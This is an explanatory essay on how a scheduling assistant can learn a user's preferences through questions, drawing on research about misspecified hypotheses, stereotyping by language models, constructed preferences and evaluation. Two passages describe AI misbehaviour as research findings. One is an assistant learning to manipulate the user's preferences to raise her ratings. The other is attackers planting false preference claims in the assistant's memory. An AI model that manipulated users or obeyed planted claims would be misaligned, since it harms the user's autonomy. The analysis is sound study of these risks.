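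Nadia's answers can't show whether the assumption is true. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, and each pattern belongs to a type, so she will fit one of the types perfectly whatever she answers. The search for her ideal time has the same problem. Suppose she likes 9:00 and 14:00 but hates the hour before lunch. The assistant asks only questions whose answers it can't already predict, so her answers can't contradict earlier ones, and after seven answers it will settle on a single ideal time even though she doesn't have one.

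To test an assumption, the assistant has to ask a question whose answer it thinks it already knows. If people who fit none of the eight types would still give the predicted answer half the time, one extra question identifies half of them and three identify seven-eighths. An assistant designed only to minimize the number of questions will never ask these. Jamieson and Nowak also developed a version of their method that asks more questions than the minimum, so that it can tolerate wrong answers and assumptions that are only roughly true.

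### Two explanations for the same refusals

Suppose Nadia has refused every meeting after 15:00 since January. She may get tired in the afternoon, or she may have to collect her child. Some of the people Berry and colleagues interviewed had reasons like the second, such as avoiding late meetings on days they shared a car.

Say the assistant starts out 60% sure that she refuses because she gets tired and 40% sure that it is because she collects a child. After twenty refusals, the assistant is very good at predicting what she will do in term time, but its belief about the reason is still 60/40 because both explanations predict each refusal equally well.

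The two explanations imply different preferences only in the school holidays, so asking the user for her reason is worth nothing for a meeting in term time. Suppose that in August the assistant can book a meeting at 16:00 or postpone it until the following week, which is worth 5 points. The 16:00 slot is worth 8 if her only reason was the school run and 2 if she gets tired. Without asking, the assistant should postpone, because 16:00 has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. If it asks for her reason first, it can expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, so the question is worth 1.2 points.

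The wording of the question also matters. A user would truthfully answer yes to "Do you mind meetings after 15:00?" whether they dislike the time of day or have to be somewhere else. Asking "Is it the time of day, or is there somewhere you have to be?" would distinguish the two explanations with one answer.

### When the true explanation is missing

That assistant's list included the right explanation. Suppose instead that Nadia refuses late slots because she collects a child, but the assistant considers only two explanations, that she gets tired after 15:00 or that she has no preference about time. It starts at 50% for each. It assumes she would refuse a late slot 90% of the time if she gets tired, and 30% of the time, for other reasons, if she has no preference.

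Each refusal is three times as likely if she gets tired, so five refusals multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243. The assistant now assigns a 99.6% probability to this explanation. But it gave the true explanation zero probability at the start, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a zero probability. Another question about her afternoons now seems worthless, so the assistant stops asking.

In August, Nadia moves three meetings to 16:00 without being asked. The assistant had put the chance of three late slots in a row at about 1 in 400. A Bayesian update depends only on how well the explanations fit relative to each other, so the assistant shifts towards the other wrong explanation even though all of them fit badly. It becomes 59% sure that she has no preference about time, just before the school run starts again in September.

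Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the same failure in a robot arm. A person pushes the arm to make it stay further away from her, but the robot can't represent keeping its distance as an objective, so it changes some other objective in a way she didn't intend. Even robots that track their uncertainty do this, because they assume that one of their hypotheses is right. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot estimate how relevant a correction is to the objectives it knows about, and learn less from corrections that fit none of them.

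A calendar assistant could do something similar by recording how probable it thought each correction was beforehand. A run of very improbable ones suggests that an explanation is missing. It could also reserve some probability for "anything else", a hypothesis that makes no particular prediction and gives every response a 50% chance. With 5% reserved at the start, the belief develops like this:

| | Gets tired | No preference | Anything else |
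|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| After five refusals in term time | 99.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| After three late meetings in August | 32% | 45% | 22% |

The assistant can't use "anything else" to decide which slot to book. But at 22%, it has good reason to ask an open question, such as "You've moved a few meetings to the late afternoon. Has something changed?"

These signals have limits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) develops a related measure for robots and acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people behave. Perhaps Nadia does get tired and was just careless in August. The measure also works less well when the robot can represent many objectives, because one of them will usually fit whatever the person does.

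The assistant won't find out that a belief is wrong if it never does anything that could show it. If it keeps every afternoon free for Nadia and she doesn't notice, it will see no difference between May and August. It should therefore occasionally check even beliefs it is sure of, and do so in different circumstances. Ten checks in term time would all have confirmed that she gets tired, but they wouldn't have shown whether she still does in August.

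### What behaviour leaves open

An assistant that only watches its user can't work out what she wants just by adding more hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

A person can be modeled as having two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much she wants it. The planner is everything that turns those wants into actions, including her biases, habits and lapses of memory. The assistant sees only the actions. Even if it had watched her long enough to predict exactly what she would do in any situation, every possible reward function would still fit, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces those same actions. In some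 of these pairs, the planner ignores the reward function altogether.

Suppose Nadia accepts every invitation and then works in the evenings to catch up. These explanations all predict this perfectly, but they call for different help:

| What she wants | How she decides | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Free evenings | She finds it hard to refuse people | Decline some invitations for her |
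| Exactly what she does | Perfectly | Accept everything |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Anything |
| The opposite of what she does | She always picks the worst option | Decline everything |

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of rival explanations like these, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that reproduces Nadia's behaviour has to contain a description of it, so none can be much shorter than that description. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add only a line or two to it. The one in the first row adds much more, because it has to specify which acceptances were mistakes and how bad each one was.

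Real biases involve many such details. In one cited experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's wants and errors would have to include such facts, so a preference for simplicity favours the three absurd explanations over the sensible one.

An assistant also can't use simplicity to tell whether Nadia wants something or its opposite. We can reverse everything she wants in the sensible explanation and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. An assistant relying on simplicity would therefore have no reason to think she wants free evenings rather than dreads them.

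Parts of the argument are informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, supporting this mainly with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The result about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture.

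*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares the problem with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions. No observation could change their relative probability, but a physicist could use either one. Nadia's assistant can't do the same, because it has to choose between accepting and declining her invitations.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

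Still, nobody believes that Nadia always picks the worst option, and her colleagues would probably agree that she has trouble saying no. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements all the time and often agree about them. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, that they couldn't have learned from observation alone. An assistant needs such assumptions too, and its designers have to decide where it gets them.

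One source is a theory of human error, usually that people mostly choose what is best for them and make random mistakes, with worse options less likely. This theory accounts for Nadia's occasional slips but not for errors she makes in the same direction every time. Fifty random mistakes in a row would be almost impossible, so the assistant takes fifty reluctant acceptances as proof that she likes meetings. Researchers have built programs that infer specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, along with preferences. But these programs find only the biases their designer listed, so a missing bias causes the same trouble as a missing explanation.

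Asking users for their reasons can also help, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker hand. Alice has very strong cards, but Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Someone who knew whether she based her decision on her cards or on Bob's manner could tell which goal she had.

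An assistant can get a rough view of this kind by asking about the user's reasons. The theorem still applies, because answering is also behavior, and a planner that made Nadia say the opposite of what she wants would fit her answers equally well. The assistant can rule this out by assuming that she is sincere, which is sensible, but it couldn't have learned that from her answers.

### Borrowing from other users

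The assistant can also start from data on other people's preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes CAPE, a program that learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asked each new user five questions about how they liked things explained. If someone disliked a conversational tone, for example, CAPE raised its estimate of how likely they were to want formal definitions, without asking about definitions.

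The researchers simulated all the users and scored the resulting explanations from 0, for one written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with full knowledge. CAPE scored between 77 and 87 in four subject areas. A program that asked no questions and gave everyone what the average user wanted scored between 72 and 82, so the five answers added 4 to 6 points beyond what other people's profiles provided. When the researchers removed the learned connections between preferences, scores stayed close to the average-user level and rose very slowly with more questions.

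A new calendar assistant may have no other users to learn from. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested whether a language model could provide the initial estimates of a person's preferences instead. They prompted the model to estimate the person's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A program converted these estimates into starting weights and revised them by Bayes' rule as the person made choices.

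The tests used real people's choices in seven datasets covering travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, the program predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than one that started with no information. The largest gain slightly overstates the advantage, because the uninformed program did worse than chance on that dataset. The advantage also faded quickly, and on three datasets a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy.

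Arcanjo and colleagues also measured how many people a company would have to survey to match the model's guesses. The number was between about 6 and 40 by a measure that penalises confident mistakes, and at most about 6 by simple accuracy on every dataset but one. The guesses are useful for an assistant's first users, but a small survey would soon replace them.

The model's estimates were also far too confident. The researchers asked it for a plausible range around each estimate and had to make those ranges about 16 times wider before the program could learn properly from people's choices. An assistant that used the original ranges would start out almost certain about Nadia's preferences and have little reason to ask her anything.

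Language models can supply part of each thing that is missing by suggesting the school run as an explanation, writing a question about reasons and interpreting the reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a model propose REVOIR's hypotheses because nobody could list everything a person might want. But REVOIR also relies on a model to simulate the user's replies, so the hypotheses and the simulated replies can share the same errors about some kinds of people, and the simulation is unlikely to reveal them.

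### The risk of stereotyping

Most of the benefit in Arcanjo and colleagues' tests came from the model's knowledge of the task, not of the person. On four of the seven datasets, its first predictions were slightly less accurate when it also received details such as the person's age, gender and income. The details helped most with trips in London, where they included whether the person had a driving licence and whether the household owned a car. Facts like these limit what someone can do, so they are probably more useful than membership of a demographic group.

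In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey participants and had the models predict each person's answers to 55 questions. The profiles made five of the seven models more accurate on average, but the models also made people seem more typical of their group than they were. For 81% of people, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. The figure was 83% for Qwen2.5-72B, and about 50% when the researchers replaced the predictions with the answers of another real member of the same group.

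Some of this pull is reasonable, because the average for similar people is a sensible first guess when an assistant knows only someone's age and job. But one of the smaller models became less accurate with profiles and still moved 69% of people towards the middle, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a conversation, the pull weakened in all the models they report, falling to 32% for GPT-5.1 but only to 72% for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the conversations were synthetic, but in a check on 80 real ones, the pull was weaker in three of four models.

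Leaving out the profile doesn't remove the risk, because a calendar contains names, job titles and email signatures. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's group to a model and found that the choice of signal could change the conclusions about bias. A designer who tests an assistant only with explicit labels might miss what it infers from a name. Stored profiles can also affect tasks where they shouldn't matter. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a profile significantly changed how well 11 of 15 models understood emotional situations, nearly always for the worse.

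*PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of how well chatbots remember their users, holds that chatbots should rely on what people have shared about themselves. It includes preferences that contradict the stereotype for a user's group, so a model can't do well by guessing from demographics.

A stereotype can do the most harm when it stops a scheduling assistant from asking a question. Suppose the assistant assumes that the chance of a school run on Thursday is 20% for women and 2% for men. Thursday is 5 points better than the alternative if there is no school run and 60 points worse if there is. Without asking, the assistant would avoid Thursday for a woman, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, and book Thursday for a man, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points. If being asked a question is as bad for the user as losing 2 points, the assistant asks women but not men, so it books Thursday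 even for fathers who have a school run.

If the assistant started with the same 11% belief about everyone, the question would be worth 0.89 × 5 = 4.45 points and the assistant would ask every user. If the 2% figure is right, asking leaves men 0.8 points worse off on average. That seems a small loss to accept to avoid leaving a child at the school gate, particularly when the 2% figure may be a language model's guess.

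## When answers differ from what the user values

An assistant can start with reasonable beliefs about Nadia's preferences, consider the right explanations for her answers, and still misjudge what she values, because her answers may not reflect a settled preference. She may form a preference only when she hears the question. She may accept a slot because it is good enough, or want something different next month. She may also get exactly what she chose and regret it.

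### Preferences that form when someone asks

The way a researcher asks can change which option people prefer. In an experiment published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people at a Las Vegas casino two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

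*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment with two bets, a safer one and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. These people preferred one bet when choosing and the other when pricing, and neither method is obviously the one that reveals their true preference.

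Slovic explains this partly by the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize. With non-cash prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. In another experiment, people chose $1,600 in 18 months over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but priced the later payment higher 75% of the time.

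Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but mostly failed. Two teams succeeded by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Nadia makes scheduling decisions repeatedly, but she faces no penalty for giving inconsistent answers.

None of these experiments involved meetings, but scheduling questions could easily have the same problem. The question "How late would you stay to get the full hour?" draws the user's attention to the time of day. A choice between an hour at 17:00 and half an hour at 11:00 may lead the user to think more about the meeting. Simon (2008) repeats other researchers' description of preferences as "more like the product of architecture than of archaeology". On this view, the assistant's question helps to form the preference it was meant to find.

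Berry and colleagues, citing a 1993 book by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, note that people feel they must fill in a field simply because it is there. If a setup form has a box for "preferred meeting length", Nadia may type 45 minutes without having thought about it, and the assistant may then shorten her meetings for years.

An assistant can allow for this by including "no view" among the possibilities. In the earlier calculation, Nadia's answer raised the probability that she prefers mornings from 70% to 95%, but only because the assistant assumed she had a preference. Suppose instead there is a 40% chance that she has none, a 42% chance that she prefers mornings and an 18% chance that she prefers afternoons. Suppose also that someone with no view agrees with whatever the question suggests 80% of the time, while someone with a preference still answers correctly 90% of the time. If the assistant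 asks "Do you prefer mornings?" and she says yes, the probability that she prefers them rises from 42% to only 53%.

A second yes to the same question would raise the assistant's belief to 57%. But if the assistant asks "Do you prefer afternoons?" and she says no, the belief rises to 84%, because someone with no view would probably have said yes again. Asking the opposite question takes extra effort to answer, so it makes sense mainly for preferences that the assistant will apply many times. If she says yes to both versions, the assistant should leave the entry blank.

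### Statements that contradict each other

Suppose Nadia says that duration matters more to her than attendance, attendance more than time of day, and time of day more than duration. No set of weights fits all three statements. As described earlier, PTIME would relax or drop one of them without telling her.

In this case, the program's choice of which statement to drop would decide her top priority:

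| Statement dropped | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Time of day over duration | Duration, attendance, time of day |
| Duration over attendance | Attendance, time of day, duration |
| Attendance over time of day | Time of day, duration, attendance |

Even if these answers were only a starting point and PTIME would learn from Nadia's later choices, the program could have recorded the conflict during setup and waited to ask her about it until it affected a real request. She could then choose between a full hour without one colleague and half an hour with both, which is much easier than repairing her own preference model.

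A user may also contradict herself because the assistant made her rank options she can't compare. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a preferential gap, meaning that neither option is better but the two aren't equally good either. Suppose Nadia can't decide between a colleague's farewell lunch and her son's school concert. If the two were exactly equal, moving the lunch to a slightly better restaurant would settle the choice, but it clearly doesn't.

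A range of utilities can represent this kind of gap, which a single number can't. If the lunch is worth between 4 and 8 and the concert between 5 and 9, the assistant has no grounds for choosing. Asking again won't narrow the ranges if she has nothing more to report, so the assistant can help more by finding out whether she could leave the lunch early.

### Slots that are good enough

Nadia may accept Tuesday at 9:00 because it is good enough, without looking for the best time. Psychologists call this satisficing. Berry and colleagues claim that scheduling is often more about satisficing than optimising, citing Leysia Palen's study of how people at Sun Microsystems used calendar software.

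Suppose Nadia accepts any slot worth at least 6 points, and she accepts one on Tuesday. The assistant can infer that the Tuesday slot is worth 6 or more, but another free slot might be worth 9. If comparing all the slots would have taken her 4 points of effort, she was right to stop looking. The assistant would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't care about the 3-point difference, because she stopped to save effort and the assistant can compare the slots with almost none.

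Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend treating many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. They would give more weight to choices people make after longer deliberation. An assistant could therefore learn less from a choice Nadia makes in two seconds than from one she makes after opening both days and comparing them, although a long pause may only mean that she was interrupted.

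Asking whether a slot was good or merely acceptable is rarely worthwhile for a single meeting, but for a weekly meeting the same 3 points add up to 60 over 20 weeks. After the first few meetings, the assistant could ask, "Is Tuesday at 9:00 working, or should I look for something better?" It should accept "it's fine" as an answer, because someone who settles for good enough may prefer fewer decisions to better slots.

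### When it depends on who is asking

Berry and colleagues' interviews showed that it can matter who is hosting a meeting. Nadia might take calls at 17:30 from her manager or a trainee she mentors, but refuse them from suppliers. Her choices about 17:30 would look inconsistent to an assistant that ignores who is calling.

A common model of this adds the other person's utility, multiplied by a weight w, to the user's own. Suppose 17:30 is worth 2 to Nadia and 9 to the caller, while 11:00 is worth 7 to her and 5 to the caller. She will choose 17:30 if 2 + 9w is greater than 7 + 5w, which means w is above 1.25. The assistant could learn from her choices that she gives both her manager and her trainee a weight above 1.25.

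But the same weight can reflect very different reasons. Nadia may take the trainee's calls because she wants him to do well, and her manager's because refusing feels risky. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish merely instrumental influence, as when someone follows a norm for convenience, from influence that is part of what the person cares about. Nadia would be delighted if the assistant could move her manager's call to 11:00 without awkwardness, but she might not want it to discourage the trainee.

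The assistant can ask a user, "Would you like me to suggest an earlier time to your manager?", but her answer won't show whether pressure from a manager ought to count at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this criticism of the weighted model, which treats social influences as given even when they work against the person's interests.

### Telling a real change from a false record

Preferences also change. Nadia may discover that she thinks better early in the day, get used to a schedule she once disliked, or decide to become a morning person. An assistant that stores preferences for a long time has to detect such changes without assuming that everything it reads is accurate.

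Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) analyse this problem in *CAPTURE*. Suppose Nadia's assistant has recorded that she takes no meetings before 10:00, then finds a line in a shared document saying she is happy to start at 8:00. She may have changed her mind, meant it only for that project, or been joking. Someone else may have planted the line to get an early slot.

Assistants often judge a new statement by how recently the user confirmed the old preference and by where the new statement came from. An attacker can time a false statement to look natural, and a user can innocently paste someone else's text into a conversation. For any rule that must decide from a given set of evidence, Hossain and colleagues prove that:

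share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how different planted and genuine claims look in that evidence. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never look alike. If TV is 0.4, the two error rates add up to at least 0.6, so a rule that accepts only 20% of planted claims must reject at least 40% of genuine ones. Reading the whole history can increase TV, but an assistant can't fully separate the two kinds of claim if they still overlap.

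Asking the user adds new evidence. Let e be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, ε the chance that the user's answer is wrong, and κ the burden of the question as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. The assistant should ask when:

e > κ + ε

Suppose a question is a tenth as bad as a mistake and Nadia's answers are wrong one time in ten, so κ + ε is 0.2. If the assistant is 70% sure that the statement is genuine, e is 0.3, which is above 0.2, so the assistant should ask. If it is 85% sure, e is 0.15, and it should accept the statement without asking.

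This result depends on several assumptions:

- Accepting a planted claim is exactly as bad as rejecting a genuine change.
- Planted and genuine claims are equally likely before the assistant looks at the evidence.
- The user's answer is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, whatever has happened before.
- The attacker can't impersonate the user or alter her answer.
- After asking, the assistant follows the answer and ignores its earlier evidence.

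An assistant can use its own estimate of how common tampering is instead of assuming that the claims are equally likely. It can also account for unequal harms. Suppose accepting a planted claim is five times as bad as rejecting a genuine change, and the assistant is 90% sure that the statement is genuine. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from accepting it and 0.9 from rejecting it. Asking has an expected loss of 0.1 for the question plus 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.14 for possible wrong answers, or 0.24 in total. The assistant should therefore ask, although the original rule would have it accept the statement.

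The assumption about answers is harder to fix. If Nadia has no settled view about early starts, her answer may depend on how the assistant words the question. Hossain and colleagues also acknowledge some circularity, because they define a genuine change partly by whether the user confirms it, which is what the assistant is asking her to do. They present the theorem as proof that asking can help, not as evidence of how accurate real answers are.

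Their program, also called CAPTURE, uses a simpler rule. It asks when its uncertainty about what to do passes a threshold, so it gives no extra weight to serious mistakes. The researchers set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. The program's other options include applying a new preference only in one context and setting a claim aside for two weeks to see whether anything supports it. For Nadia, the assistant could allow 8:00 meetings for the one project and leave her other mornings unchanged.

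In 480 simulated episodes, this worked better overall than relying on either clue by itself:

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Planted claims that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Accept only statements from the user's own channel | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

Questions accounted for only 3.6 points of the 83.5%. About a fifth of them were unnecessary, and the program failed to ask in 30% of the cases where it should have. An attacker with the program's released weights more than doubled the success rate of planted claims, to 24.7%. Trusting the user's own channel was no worse, with a 22.1% success rate under a similar attack. The episodes were synthetic and not about calendars, so the percentages matter less than the finding that careful record-keeping contributed more than questions.

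### What Nadia chooses and what she cares about

Suppose Nadia chooses to accept every evening call but wishes she didn't. If the assistant asks her on a quiet Sunday, she says she prefers evenings without calls. Her values give her reasons both to accept and to decline, because she wants to be a dependable colleague and also wants to be there when her son goes to bed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that an assistant can't tell from Nadia's acceptances alone whether they are mistakes. Her Sunday wish may be mistaken too, because she may have slept badly or feel that a good parent ought to say it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each thing she cares about, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Nadia may weigh work and home differently on Sunday than at 17:55 with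 a client waiting, without any change in her values.

One answer is that the assistant should satisfy her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This respects her authority over her own life, because the standard is still what she wants. It also explains how she can make mistakes, since she may not realise that she took 14 evening calls last month, or that nine of the callers were free in the afternoon. The assistant would give her these facts and ask, "Would you like me to offer those callers an afternoon slot first?"

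It is hard to decide which facts and how much reflection to include. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that correcting preferences, for example by removing biases or asking which preferences people want to have, relies on ideas about good reasons that the preferences don't contain. A supporter of such corrections could reply that the assistant can get those ideas from Nadia. If she says she makes her worst decisions when she agrees to things under time pressure, the assistant can give those decisions less weight without imposing its own standard.

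Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. They argue that a preference is just a ranking without the reasons behind it, so it doesn't show how to apply it to a new case. Nadia might refuse late meetings because of her son's bedtime or because she is exhausted, and only the second reason would still apply while he is away at camp. An assistant that serves her values would ask, "What would you like to keep your evenings for?"

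They also argue that an assistant should follow the standards of its role, which include admitting uncertainty, leaving hard choices to the user, letting her values change without manipulating them, and respecting other people. These standards apply even where Nadia's preferences give no guidance or favor the wrong action. If she would prefer the assistant to invent a scheduling conflict to get her out of a call, a good assistant might offer to decline the call politely instead.

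An assistant that puts Nadia's values above her requests risks paternalism. It could block a call she really wants to take because of something she said months ago. Values may also be no more fixed than preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which extends the criticism of preference-based methods, describes values as constructed in particular social and cultural settings. Asking about values could therefore shape them, just as asking about prices shaped people's preferences between bets.

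For most bookings, the two views hardly differ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. Choosing between Tuesday and Thursday is normally such a task, but deciding whether Nadia should have evening calls at all is not, because it affects her life outside the calendar. A sensible assistant would use her ordinary preferences to schedule a meeting, and ask about her reasons before creating or changing a standing rule.

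### Questions that change the user

An assistant can make a user more satisfied by improving their schedule or by getting them to expect less. "Shall I keep your evening calls as they are?" and "Shall I start moving your evening calls?" ask about the same choice, but yes is the easy answer to both, so the wording can influence whether the calls are moved. Defaults have a similar effect because the user accepts them by doing nothing. If the assistant always proposes whatever is easiest to arrange, the user may gradually come to think of that as their own preference.

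*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how an assistant could come to influence a user's preferences without anyone intending it. Standard training methods assume that these preferences stay the same. The paper instead lets the assistant's actions change how the user rates later outcomes.

Suppose Nadia rates a week with evening calls at 3 and a week without them at 6. The assistant could protect her evenings for ten weeks, for a total of 60. Or it could keep booking the calls and praise her commitment until, after two weeks, she rates such weeks at 9. That gives a total of 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78, although by her original preferences those ten weeks were worth only 30. An assistant trained to maximise her ratings as she gives them will learn to persuade her.

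In this example, persuasion produces a higher total only after more than four weeks, so an assistant that planned only four weeks ahead would have no reason to try it. But a short planning period can encourage other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets attention at first but eventually loses trust. An assistant could likewise mark every question "urgent" to get quick replies, even if this eventually led Nadia to stop opening them.

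Judging everything by her original preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant would keep trying to prevent evening calls even if she later took a job she loved that involved them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows only policies that every version of the user would rate at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing. When the versions disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only policy allowed.

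They define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how those preferences would have developed if the system had taken no action. Nobody can observe that alternative for Nadia alone, but designers can compare groups of users who receive different wordings or defaults. Designers can also avoid rewarding the assistant for agreement alone, and store each answer with its date and the exact question so that Nadia can later see how a standing rule began.

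### What more questions can't settle

More questions can help when the assistant lacks a fact Nadia can supply, such as why she refuses a slot, whether a change applies to only one project, or whether an acceptable time is causing trouble. They help much less when she has no view yet, and they can do harm when the assistant is steering her towards an answer.

They also can't settle whether Nadia's earlier or later wishes have authority. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders some. Nadia might similarly tell her assistant in January to refuse evening calls, then ask for one in June. If the assistant asks her in June, her answer will reflect what she wants then. It could have asked in January how to handle a change of mind, and she might have chosen a one-day wait or three exceptions a month. That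 would make the arrangement clearer, but someone would still have to decide whether she can cancel it.

Her colleagues' interests raise a similar problem. In PTIME, the organiser considered other people's general preferences when choosing a time, and the invitees could then accept or decline. An assistant that counts only Nadia's effort would write to both colleagues to save her one question. If each question takes one point of effort to answer, that saves her 1 point and takes 2 from them. Protecting her evenings can also burden others: if she is in London and the caller is in San Francisco, moving a call from 18:00 to 14:00 London time means a 6:00 start for the caller.

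An assistant could ask everyone to rate the slots, but it would still need a way to combine the ratings:

| Slot | Nadia | First colleague | Second colleague | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:00 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Thursday 16:00 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The assistant would choose Tuesday if it added the ratings, but Thursday if it protected the person who would be worst off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that adding ratings also assumes that one person's points mean the same as another's, which can't be established from the ratings. If the assistant instead protects the lowest rating, anyone who learns the rule can veto a slot by rating it 1.

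They suggest that people agree on the standards their AI systems should follow, instead of leaving a system to maximise combined preferences. A team could agree, for example, that nobody takes the worst slot twice in a row, and that an assistant asks its own user before anyone else. The members would have to negotiate these rules themselves, but their assistants could then apply them without asking everyone again for each meeting.

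## Testing whether the questions were worth asking

An assistant uses its own probabilities to estimate a question's value before asking it. If it overestimates how much it will learn from Nadia, it will predict a gain from nearly every question and ask too many. Testing whether the questions helped means comparing her meetings with the ones she would have had if the assistant had asked less, or asked about something else.

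### Four versions to compare

A fair test runs the assistant against other versions of itself that have the same calendars, requests and search program. Four are particularly useful:

| Version | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Never asks and never learns | Whether questions and learning help at all |
| Always asks before booking | Whether choosing when to ask saves effort without making schedules worse |
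| Ranks schedules with random preferences | Whether the preference model has any effect on what the user gets |
| Learns only from corrections | Whether asking adds to what the user would have taught it anyway |

Designers can easily forget to test a version of the assistant that uses random preferences. If Nadia does just as well when random weights rank her slots, her answers didn't help, however sensible the questions seemed.

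For each version, the tester should record the number of questions and corrections, the user's time and the quality of the final schedule. The user's time includes reading questions she doesn't answer, getting back to work afterwards and moving meetings.

Quality is the hardest of these to measure. A good method is to show Nadia the booked slot later, along with several others that were free when it was booked, in random order, and have her rate them all without knowing which one the assistant chose. The assistant's own preference model can't replace her ratings, because a model that is wrong about her will still give its own bookings high scores. Checking whether she accepted the slot isn't enough either, since she may accept one worth 6 when another worth 9 was free.

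The tester also has to decide who gets which version. If Nadia uses the questioning version in March and the silent one in April, any difference in results may only mean that April was quieter, and the silent version must not keep her answers from March. Randomly assigning each user to one version avoids both problems but needs more people.

For questions about a single meeting, the assistant can run a smaller experiment by itself. It could randomly withhold one in five of the questions it decides to ask, and book its best guess instead. Comparing those bookings with the ones made after asking shows how much the questions helped. The assistant should always ask about possible hard constraints, because a wrong guess could make someone miss a school pick-up. This method doesn't work for lasting preferences, because an answer given on Monday also improves Thursday's booking, even if the assistant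 withholds Thursday's question.

### When the questions pay for themselves

Suppose the assistant asks Nadia 12 questions when she starts using it, and each takes her 20 seconds. That is 240 seconds. Suppose her answers save her two corrections a month at 90 seconds each, or 180 seconds. The questions then pay for themselves after 240 / 180 = 1.33 months, which is about six weeks. These figures are purely illustrative, but they show which assumptions matter:

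| Change to the example | Time to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks |
| The answers save only one correction a month | 12 weeks |
| Each question also costs 25 seconds of getting back to work | 13 weeks |
| The same 25 seconds, but all 12 questions come in one sitting | 6 weeks |
| Each correction also takes two colleagues 30 seconds each | 3½ weeks |

If the assistant also asked nine new questions a month, answering them would take 180 seconds and use up the whole saving, so it would never break even. Asking saves time overall only if Nadia's preferences stay the same for longer than the break-even period. Time saved also doesn't measure how good the meetings are, and a question that prevents a missed school run is worth asking even if it saves no time.

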